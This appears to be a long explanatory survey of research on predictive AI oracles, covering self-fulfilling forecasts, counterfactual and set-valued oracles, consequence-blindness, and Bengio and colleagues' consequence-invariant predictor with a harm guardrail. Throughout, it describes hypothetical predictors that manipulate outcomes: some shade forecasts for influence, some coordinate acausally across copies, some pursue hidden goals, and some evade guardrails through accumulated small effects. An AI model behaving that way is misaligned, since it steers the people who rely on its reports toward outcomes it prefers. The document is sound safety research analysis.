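When several forecasts would stay true once read, someone or something has to choose among them. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that this choice is the real danger, since a capable system could use it to bring about outcomes it prefers. He accepts that an oracle influences people, because they consult it in order to be influenced. He rejects the counterfactual question because its premise, that nobody learns the answer, is false once anyone reads it.

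His oracle reports a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule. Suppose a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if announced. An oracle that picked one of them would be choosing her company's chance of success. Reporting a set avoids this, but the rule has to exclude needlessly wide sets, because an oracle that always answered "somewhere between 0% and 100%" would never be wrong.

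Let *f*(*C*) be the chance of the event if the oracle announces the set *C*. Readers may take only part of the set seriously, such as its highest figure, so Heitzig requires that

*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* }

The set *C* contains exactly the chances that could result from readers adopting some subset of it. The empty subset represents getting no answer, so *C* always includes the no-information baseline *f*(∅). Several sets may meet this requirement, and the oracle reports the smallest. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest one exists, because adding members to *C* never removes chances from the right-hand side.

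Heitzig builds the set by starting with the baseline, adding the chance that would result from announcing the baseline, then adding the chances that would result from announcing each part of this larger set, and so on. He also considers a version that requires the answer to be an unbroken interval. He proves that this interval runs from the baseline to the self-fulfilling answer that repeated corrections would reach. The proof mainly assumes that a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, and that announcing a range never causes a reaction outside the reactions to the single figures in it.

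The toy market can satisfy both. For the company with a baseline of 6, repeated corrections lead to 10.5, so the oracle reports "6 to 10.5". A counterfactual oracle would answer 6, and an ordinary oracle would answer 10.5. If investors act on the midpoint, 8.25, the company makes 9.15, which is inside the range.

The epidemic violates the first assumption, because a higher forecast lowers the chance. The corresponding interval would be 40% to 60%, but that would be wrong because readers who acted on the 60% would reduce the chance to 30%. Another of Heitzig's results covers this case if people react linearly to the midpoint of whatever range they adopt. The answer is then the smallest interval containing every step of the correction sequence, from 60% to 30% to 45% and so on. That gives "30% to 60%", which includes the stable 40%. If people act on the midpoint, 45%, the chance is 37.5%, which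 is within the range.

So the method gives true but wide answers in both examples. They are wide partly because an interval has to include values that can't occur. If people read any part of "30% to 60%", the chance is between 30% and 45%, and if they ignore it, the chance is exactly 60%, so it never falls between 45% and 60%. Similarly, the company can never make a profit of 7. Heitzig's original version allows gaps, so it can leave such values out, but its answers may be awkward to report. In a numerical version of the startup example, the set was a continuous range from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%.

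That set contains neither 80% nor 90%, because the baseline was 40% and corrections from there lead down to 10%. Heitzig offers a more even-handed variant that includes every self-fulfilling answer, but for the founder it gives "10% to 90%", which would hardly help her decide. For the bank, the original rule gives just 5%, the same as a counterfactual oracle. But the rule takes no account of which outcomes are harmful. If the chance of a run were 60% without a forecast, it would give an interval from 60% to 98%, and publishing that would presumably cause the panic.

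Answering with a set also gives some of the choice of outcome to whoever summarises the answer. If newspapers report "30% to 60%" as "up to 60%", the chance of an epidemic is 30%, and if they report it as "as low as 30%", the chance is 45%. Both outcomes are consistent with the oracle's answer, but an editor now has the influence that Heitzig did not want the oracle to have.

Finally, the method requires knowing *f*. Heitzig suggests training a network to predict what would happen after each possible report, and having a separate search use those predictions to find the set. The network's score would depend only on its accuracy, as long as training never rewarded it for which set the search found. But outcomes can be observed only for the report the oracle makes, and he lists estimating the outcomes of the other reports as an open problem. To learn the epidemic's reaction function from experience,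 the ministry would have to publish different figures in different winters, including some it knew were wrong. It would also need winters with no forecast to learn the baseline, and would lose as much in each as in an erased episode.

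## 2023–2026: Predictors trained without any signal from consequences

An epidemic might have a 60% chance of happening this winter if nobody reads a predictor's forecast, while a forecast of 40% would be accurate if people read it and responded. Ordinary training doesn't determine which number the predictor will report, because developers usually train it on historical records that its own forecasts didn't influence. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein point out that predictors which fit such records equally well can behave very differently once people act on their forecasts.

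Suppose one predictor predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, while another allows for people's reactions. Their forecasts agree for every past winter, so they have the same loss, and training on more past winters wouldn't favor either one. In the first winter of real use, one predicts 60% and the other 40%. A language model could easily learn to allow for reactions because, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes, its training text probably includes people reasoning about the effects of their own predictions.

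A predictor that allows for reactions must choose between 5% and 98% for the bank. If it learned to maximise its expected score, it will choose 98%. If it learned only to report its estimates truthfully, either answer will do, and something else must determine which one it gives. Hudson and Treutlein see some reason to expect truthful reporting, because both kinds of predictor have to estimate the probabilities, and maximising the score takes extra calculation that doesn't improve the score on historical records.

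### Which world, and whose influence

A counterfactual oracle describes a world that its forecast doesn't influence, while a factual oracle describes the real world. Separately from this distinction, Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle consequence-aware if it considers its influence when choosing what to say, and consequence-blind if it doesn't.

| | Consequence-blind | Consequence-aware |
|---|---|---|
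| Factual | Forecasts the real world without recognising the forecaster in it as itself | Chooses the 98% forecast for the bank because it scores best |
| Counterfactual | Reports the unread-world answer | Describes the unread world, but may distort the description to change the real one |

People often do what the bottom right case describes. Someone asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight answers about a fictional world, but may choose the answer that impresses their friends. An oracle that is also partly optimizing for influence, like the one that skewed its forecasts by a few points, does the same. Hudson and Treutlein therefore hold that a counterfactual oracle is safer than a factual one only to the extent that it is consequence-blind.

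The side interest could be in forecasting itself. An oracle that wants the highest total accuracy over its lifetime would prefer a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that wants the lowest total error would prefer that people stop asking. Either could gain by misreporting what would happen if its answer went unread, even though it understands that the question is about that case.

The surest protection would be an oracle that doesn't know people see its forecasts. Hudson and Treutlein prefer this in principle but think it much harder to build than an oracle that knows it has readers and predicts only what would happen if no one read the forecast. Developers would have to find and remove the oracle's knowledge that it has readers, or censor the training data so thoroughly that it could never infer this. It might infer this just from knowing that machines can make predictions.

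A myopic oracle, which optimizes the score of only one forecast, may still take its other forecasts into account. A causal oracle considers only what its answer brings about, while an acausal one also considers what its answer is evidence of, including how copies of itself will answer. Suppose an oracle receives ten questions, and shading any one answer lowers that answer's score by 0.01 but raises the score of each of the other nine by 0.005. A myopic causal oracle won't shade, because shading would only lower its score. A myopic acausal oracle expects the other nine instances to decide as it does, so it shades, gaining 0.045 from their shading and losing 0.01 from its own. On historical records, shading one answer doesn't improve the score of any other, so the two oracles give identical answers.

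Hudson and Treutlein conclude that full consequence-blindness is ideal but unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knows how to make it more likely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls the concept rather nebulous because a forecast can affect so many things, including which questions people ask next and how many they ask. It also questions whether a predictor would necessarily have anything as definite as a decision theory for developers to control.

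### Describing a world in which nobody listens

Armstrong's sequence predictor always answered as though a message announcing an erasure had just arrived. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers getting a similar effect with a prompt. A language model predicts what text is likely to follow a prompt. On this view, the prompt is evidence about the world, and a good enough model infers what sort of world would contain it. Developers could therefore describe a world in which nobody reads the model's output and ask what happens there, without special training or erasing any answers.

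People who build a powerful predictor seldom ignore it, so a model predicting a world where its output goes unread may infer an unusual cause, such as a deceptive AI that has already taken over. Its forecast would then come from the kind of world in which texts are most dangerous to read.

A better prompt describes people who committed in advance to ignore the output if a quantum random number generator produced a certain value, which it then did. This is close to a real erasure policy, and sensible people might well adopt it, so the described world can stay ordinary. But a prompt can only describe what people observed, so it can't guarantee that the draw was really random.

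Suppose the model assigns a 0.01% probability to a hostile AI controlling the generator and always making it output "ignore". How much an "ignore" result raises that probability depends on how unlikely the result would be without interference.

| Stated chance of "ignore" | Model's probability that a hostile AI controls the generator |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| One in a million | 99% |

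When answers are actually erased, a smaller erasure probability means people lose fewer of them, but here it makes the described world more sinister. A team could state a 50% chance of erasure, but keeping its word would mean losing half its answers.

The people in the described world, having seen a very unlikely number come up, also have some reason to suspect that they are in a simulation, and might stop behaving like people in our world. *Conditioning Predictive Models* is generally pessimistic about this approach for the further reason that other predictors may still be forecasting what the ignored model would have said. It is somewhat more hopeful about prompts that describe a world with no powerful AI at all.

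It also suggests asking only about the past. If a model's training data end in March and its developers finish it in June, they can ask about April, which no answer can now change. This limits them to a period of a few months, unless they describe an altered past and the model predicts as if it were real. The model's existence is also evidence about what happened after March, so the model might skew its account of April towards events that lead to its creation.

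### Scientist AI and its second opinion

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of question as one safeguard in a larger design called Scientist AI. One part of the system generates theories that could explain its data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Training adjusts only the system's own parameters to fit a fixed body of data, and the system keeps no memory from one question to the next.

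Users can ask how likely an event is on the assumption that the system's answer has no influence, for example because someone deletes it at once. Bengio and colleagues cite Armstrong's 2017 paper on counterfactual oracles for the use of such questions to avoid self-fulfilling prophecies and tampering with rewards. The assumption needn't be true, but it must be consistent with what the system has learned, because of how conditional probability works:

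P(run | answer deleted) = P(run and answer deleted) / P(answer deleted)

If the training data rule out the deletion, both quantities on the right are zero and their ratio is undefined, so every answer fits the training objective equally well. Bengio and colleagues worry that a predictor with a hidden goal could then pick whichever answer moves events towards that goal.

A premise that is merely very unlikely causes nearly as much trouble in practice. If the deletion has a probability of one in a million and the network's estimates are off by about as much, the ratio could come out almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Actual erasures avoid this problem because an erasure probability of 1% makes deletion a common event with recorded outcomes.

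The proposed remedy is to run a second instance of the system, which estimates whether showing people the answer would cause harm but doesn't change the answer. In the version of the bank example where the chance of a run is 60% if nobody reads a forecast, publishing that figure raises the chance to 98%. The second instance can predict this and advise against publication, whereas a counterfactual oracle has no incentive to consider the effects of publication.

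The check tests for harm, not truth. If the ill-defined premise leads the system to say that the chance of a run is 3%, the answer would pass because publishing it would keep depositors calm, even though nothing in the data supports it. Withholding an answer may also start a panic if depositors know that the system does so when the truth would cause one.

Hidden goals might also enter through the theories. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system favors short theories by halving a theory's prior probability for each extra bit of description, so ten bits of hidden instructions would cut it by a factor of 1,024. But the size of this penalty depends on how much extra description a goal requires. Any good theory of human affairs already describes many agents with goals, and pointing to one of them might take few bits. Bengio and colleagues call for more research on this threat.

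### A fixed dataset and no reward for results

In July 2026 Bengio and a larger group of colleagues turned the proposal into a formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in the outcomes its predictions cause. They aim to ensure this through consequence-invariant training, which selects a predictor without any feedback from the effects of deployed predictions.

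The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior (a starting view of the world) and a fixed dataset. Training penalises departures from those probabilities. Rewards and penalties must not depend on what happens, or what anyone expects to happen, after people read an answer.

The rule covers more than reinforcement learning. A company might train two versions of a bank forecaster, try both with the public, and keep the one with the better record. A version that forecasts a 98% chance of a bank run will score better than one that forecasts 5%, so the company will tend to keep the version that causes runs, even if neither version has a goal. Consequence-invariant training forbids this and requires developers to choose between versions using only the fixed data. A business may find that hard to accept, since it normally decides which product to keep by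 how well each does with customers.

Language models may pick up human drives by imitating human writing, so Bengio and colleagues would record most training text as the fact that a particular source made a particular statement. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would be recorded as something the society said in 2025, and the predictor would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Similarly, the predictor would learn to explain a person's wish to survive rather than to continue the text as though the wish were its own.

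### Relabelling the future

"No reward for consequences" describes the training code. Bengio and colleagues also offer a mathematical definition, based on swapping the names of future events. Take a relabelling σ that leaves the past alone and gives every possible future the same prior probability as the one it replaces. A predictor *Q* is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabelling, statement *y* and context *x*,

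*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

The predictor must treat two futures alike if nothing in the past or the prior distinguishes them. The posterior always satisfies this condition. Training satisfies it if relabelling a predictor before an update has the same effect as relabelling it afterwards, because then no update favours one of the equivalent futures.

One example is a marker that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor forecasts the chance of a step to the right. People read the forecast, and the actual chance becomes whatever the predictor said, within limits of 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling, so the predictor could steer the marker in either direction without ever being wrong. The prior stays the same when left and right are swapped, so an invariant predictor's forecasts at mirror-image positions must add up to 100%.

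| Forecast of a step to the right | Steering towards +5 | Steering towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| At position −3 | 75% | 75% |
| At position +3 | 75% | 25% |
| Sum | 150% | 100% |

The definition rules out steering towards +5, but it allows steering towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the protection depends on how many symmetries the world has.

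The bank has no obvious symmetry of this kind. A forecast of 5% leads to a run 5% of the time and one of 98% leads to a run 98% of the time, so swapping them would change the probability of a run. The definition probably doesn't determine which of the two a predictor favours. In such cases, the protection has to come from the ban on rewarding results and from how people choose which answer to publish.

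### Knowing its own effects

The predictor can know about its own influence. Bengio and colleagues treat publishing a forecast as an action, separate from the predictor's estimate, and write do(publish *q*) for publishing *q*. The predictor can then estimate the probability of an event separately for each forecast that might be published. For the bank, the probability of a run is 5% given do(publish 5%) and 98% given do(publish 50%) or do(publish 98%).

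This largely answers Hudson and Treutlein's complaint about historical data, because the question now specifies which world the predictor should describe. But the predictor still has to learn what each question means. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts change outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. Experiments would have to show whether a network can generalise from these situations to a national bank.

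Training might also use imagined chains of events in which a published forecast affects what happens next. A network could then reduce its error by adjusting the imagined forecast until the imagined events became easy to predict, which is the same incentive as in the bank-run example. To prevent this, developers block the error signal from passing back through the published forecast. The network can still learn what a forecast causes, but training doesn't reward it for choosing forecasts that make events easier to predict.

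Separate software, the scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a forecast that stays true once people read it:

*q* = *Q*(event | do(publish *q*))

If several forecasts meet this condition, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit rules that people can inspect, such as picking the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of a specified harm. In the table, depositors react to published forecasts as before, and the third column shows how this differs from erasure.

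| Question | Counterfactual oracle's forecast, and the result of publishing it | Scaffold's forecast, which comes true |
|---|---|---|
| Bank run, 5% if nobody reads a forecast | 5%, then 5% | 5% |
| Bank run, 60% if nobody reads a forecast | 60%, then 98% | 5% |
| Company's profit | 6, then 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Epidemic | 60%, then 30% | 40% |

In the second row, the scaffold prevents a probable bank run by announcing that a run is unlikely. In the company's case, the scaffold publishes the figure that erasure was designed to avoid.

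Sometimes no forecast would be accurate once published. Suppose that people get vaccinated only if the published chance of an epidemic is at least 50%, and that this cuts the real chance from 70% to 20%. Bengio and colleagues say that the scaffold can then publish roughly the forecast with the smallest error, which here is just under 50%. A forecast of 49% would be off by 21 points because the real chance would stay at 70%, while a forecast of 50% would be off by 30 points because the real chance would fall to 20%.

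The code therefore makes a choice with large effects, and oracles were supposed to leave such choices to people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that if developers could specify which outcomes were desirable and reward forecasts that produced them, they would in effect be building an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that the complete system may be an agent, but they want all of its agency to be in rules that an auditor can read, and none in the network. This is better than a panic that nobody chose, but someone still has to write the rules, and people with different politics may disagree about them.

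### A ceiling on dangerous predictors

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how much publishing it would raise the chance of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. The scaffold measures the increase in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold. Raising the chance of a run from 60% to 98% raises the log-odds from 0.41 to 3.89.

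This guardrail is only as good as the predictor behind it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if a system using it as its own guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm above an overall limit. They then bound the chance that training produces one. First they sort predictors into bands with nearly the same loss. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins, when the network's parameters are random. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. Then, at every stage of training,

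P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

The bound holds because at most a share *C* × *R* of the predictors in any band is dangerous, so the average over all bands can't exceed *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were a million, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If *C* were a trillion, the bound would be 100% and therefore uninformative.

The argument therefore depends on whether the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues illustrate *R* with a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To severely harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors would make any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

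They offer the figure only to illustrate the scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. That would be a poor assumption, because a predictor that wrongly treats growing emotional dependence as harmless could make all 10,000 errors through that one mistake. If one predictor in a million in some band made this mistake, *R* would be at least one in a million. Their more detailed version of the argument allows for this, and they acknowledge that it can fail if harmful errors line up with ways the network can vary without much affecting its loss.

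The argument for a small *C* is that training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. This makes a small *C* plausible, but the theorem assumes it. Such an accident needn't be unlikely, because training strongly favours some features of networks over others, and nobody knows which of those features are associated with danger.

Nobody can calculate *R* or *C* directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Random networks hardly ever have a low loss, so even a very large sample of them would provide little information about the bands where training ends up. A fallback argument, which uses neither number, is that the system would be safe if training came close enough to the posterior and a guardrail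 using the posterior were adequate. But this covers only the end of training.

The assumption about the guardrail is substantial, because answers that each pass it could together make a harm likely. Suppose 100 answers each raise the log-odds of some harm by 0.05, a small enough increase to pass. If the effects add up, they raise a 1% chance of that harm to about 60%. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must separately check or assume that this doesn't happen. They also define danger by what the posterior predicts, so if the data contain too little about a hazard, both the predictor and the definition may miss it.

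The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, attacks through the wording of questions, or a prior and dataset engineered to cause harm. It applies to a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave interacting predictors to future work. They say that specifying harm well enough to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they think an imperfect specification is enough here because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it.

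### How this compares with erasure

A counterfactual oracle keeps getting labels from current cases through erasures, though slowly, so it eventually learns about changes such as a government beginning to insure deposits. A predictor trained on a fixed dataset has to work out the effects of such a change from past data. Bengio and colleagues assume that whatever governs future events also governed some past ones, as when depositors in another country reacted to insurance. Developers can add new observations for a later training run, but earlier forecasts will have influenced those observations. If the records show which forecasts people read, the predictor can allow for that influence. Otherwise it may repeat the mistake of a pre-eclampsia score that rates successfully treated women as low-risk.

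The two methods could complement each other. The guardrail has to estimate what happens when the system stays silent, and random erasures would supply unbiased examples. Adding these examples to the next dataset seems consistent with consequence-invariant training, as long as nobody uses them to reward a predictor for its effects.

Neither method guarantees that the network won't acquire goals of its own. Erasure penalises a goal only when it makes a hidden forecast less accurate, and does so very slowly if the distortion is small. Consequence-invariant training tries to remove the sources of such goals. Bengio and colleagues also rely on the predictor learning from the specially prepared data, so they don't start from an existing language model, which would be the cheapest way to get a capable predictor. They do suggest fine-tuning an existing model as an experiment, to see whether the method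 makes it safer or better at reasoning.

Researchers have tried erasure only in toy settings, such as the market of 26 fictional companies. The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It specifies how the prepared data should look but gives no finished algorithm for preparing them. It also leaves for future work a test of whether the predictor learns to separate "someone said this" from "this is true".
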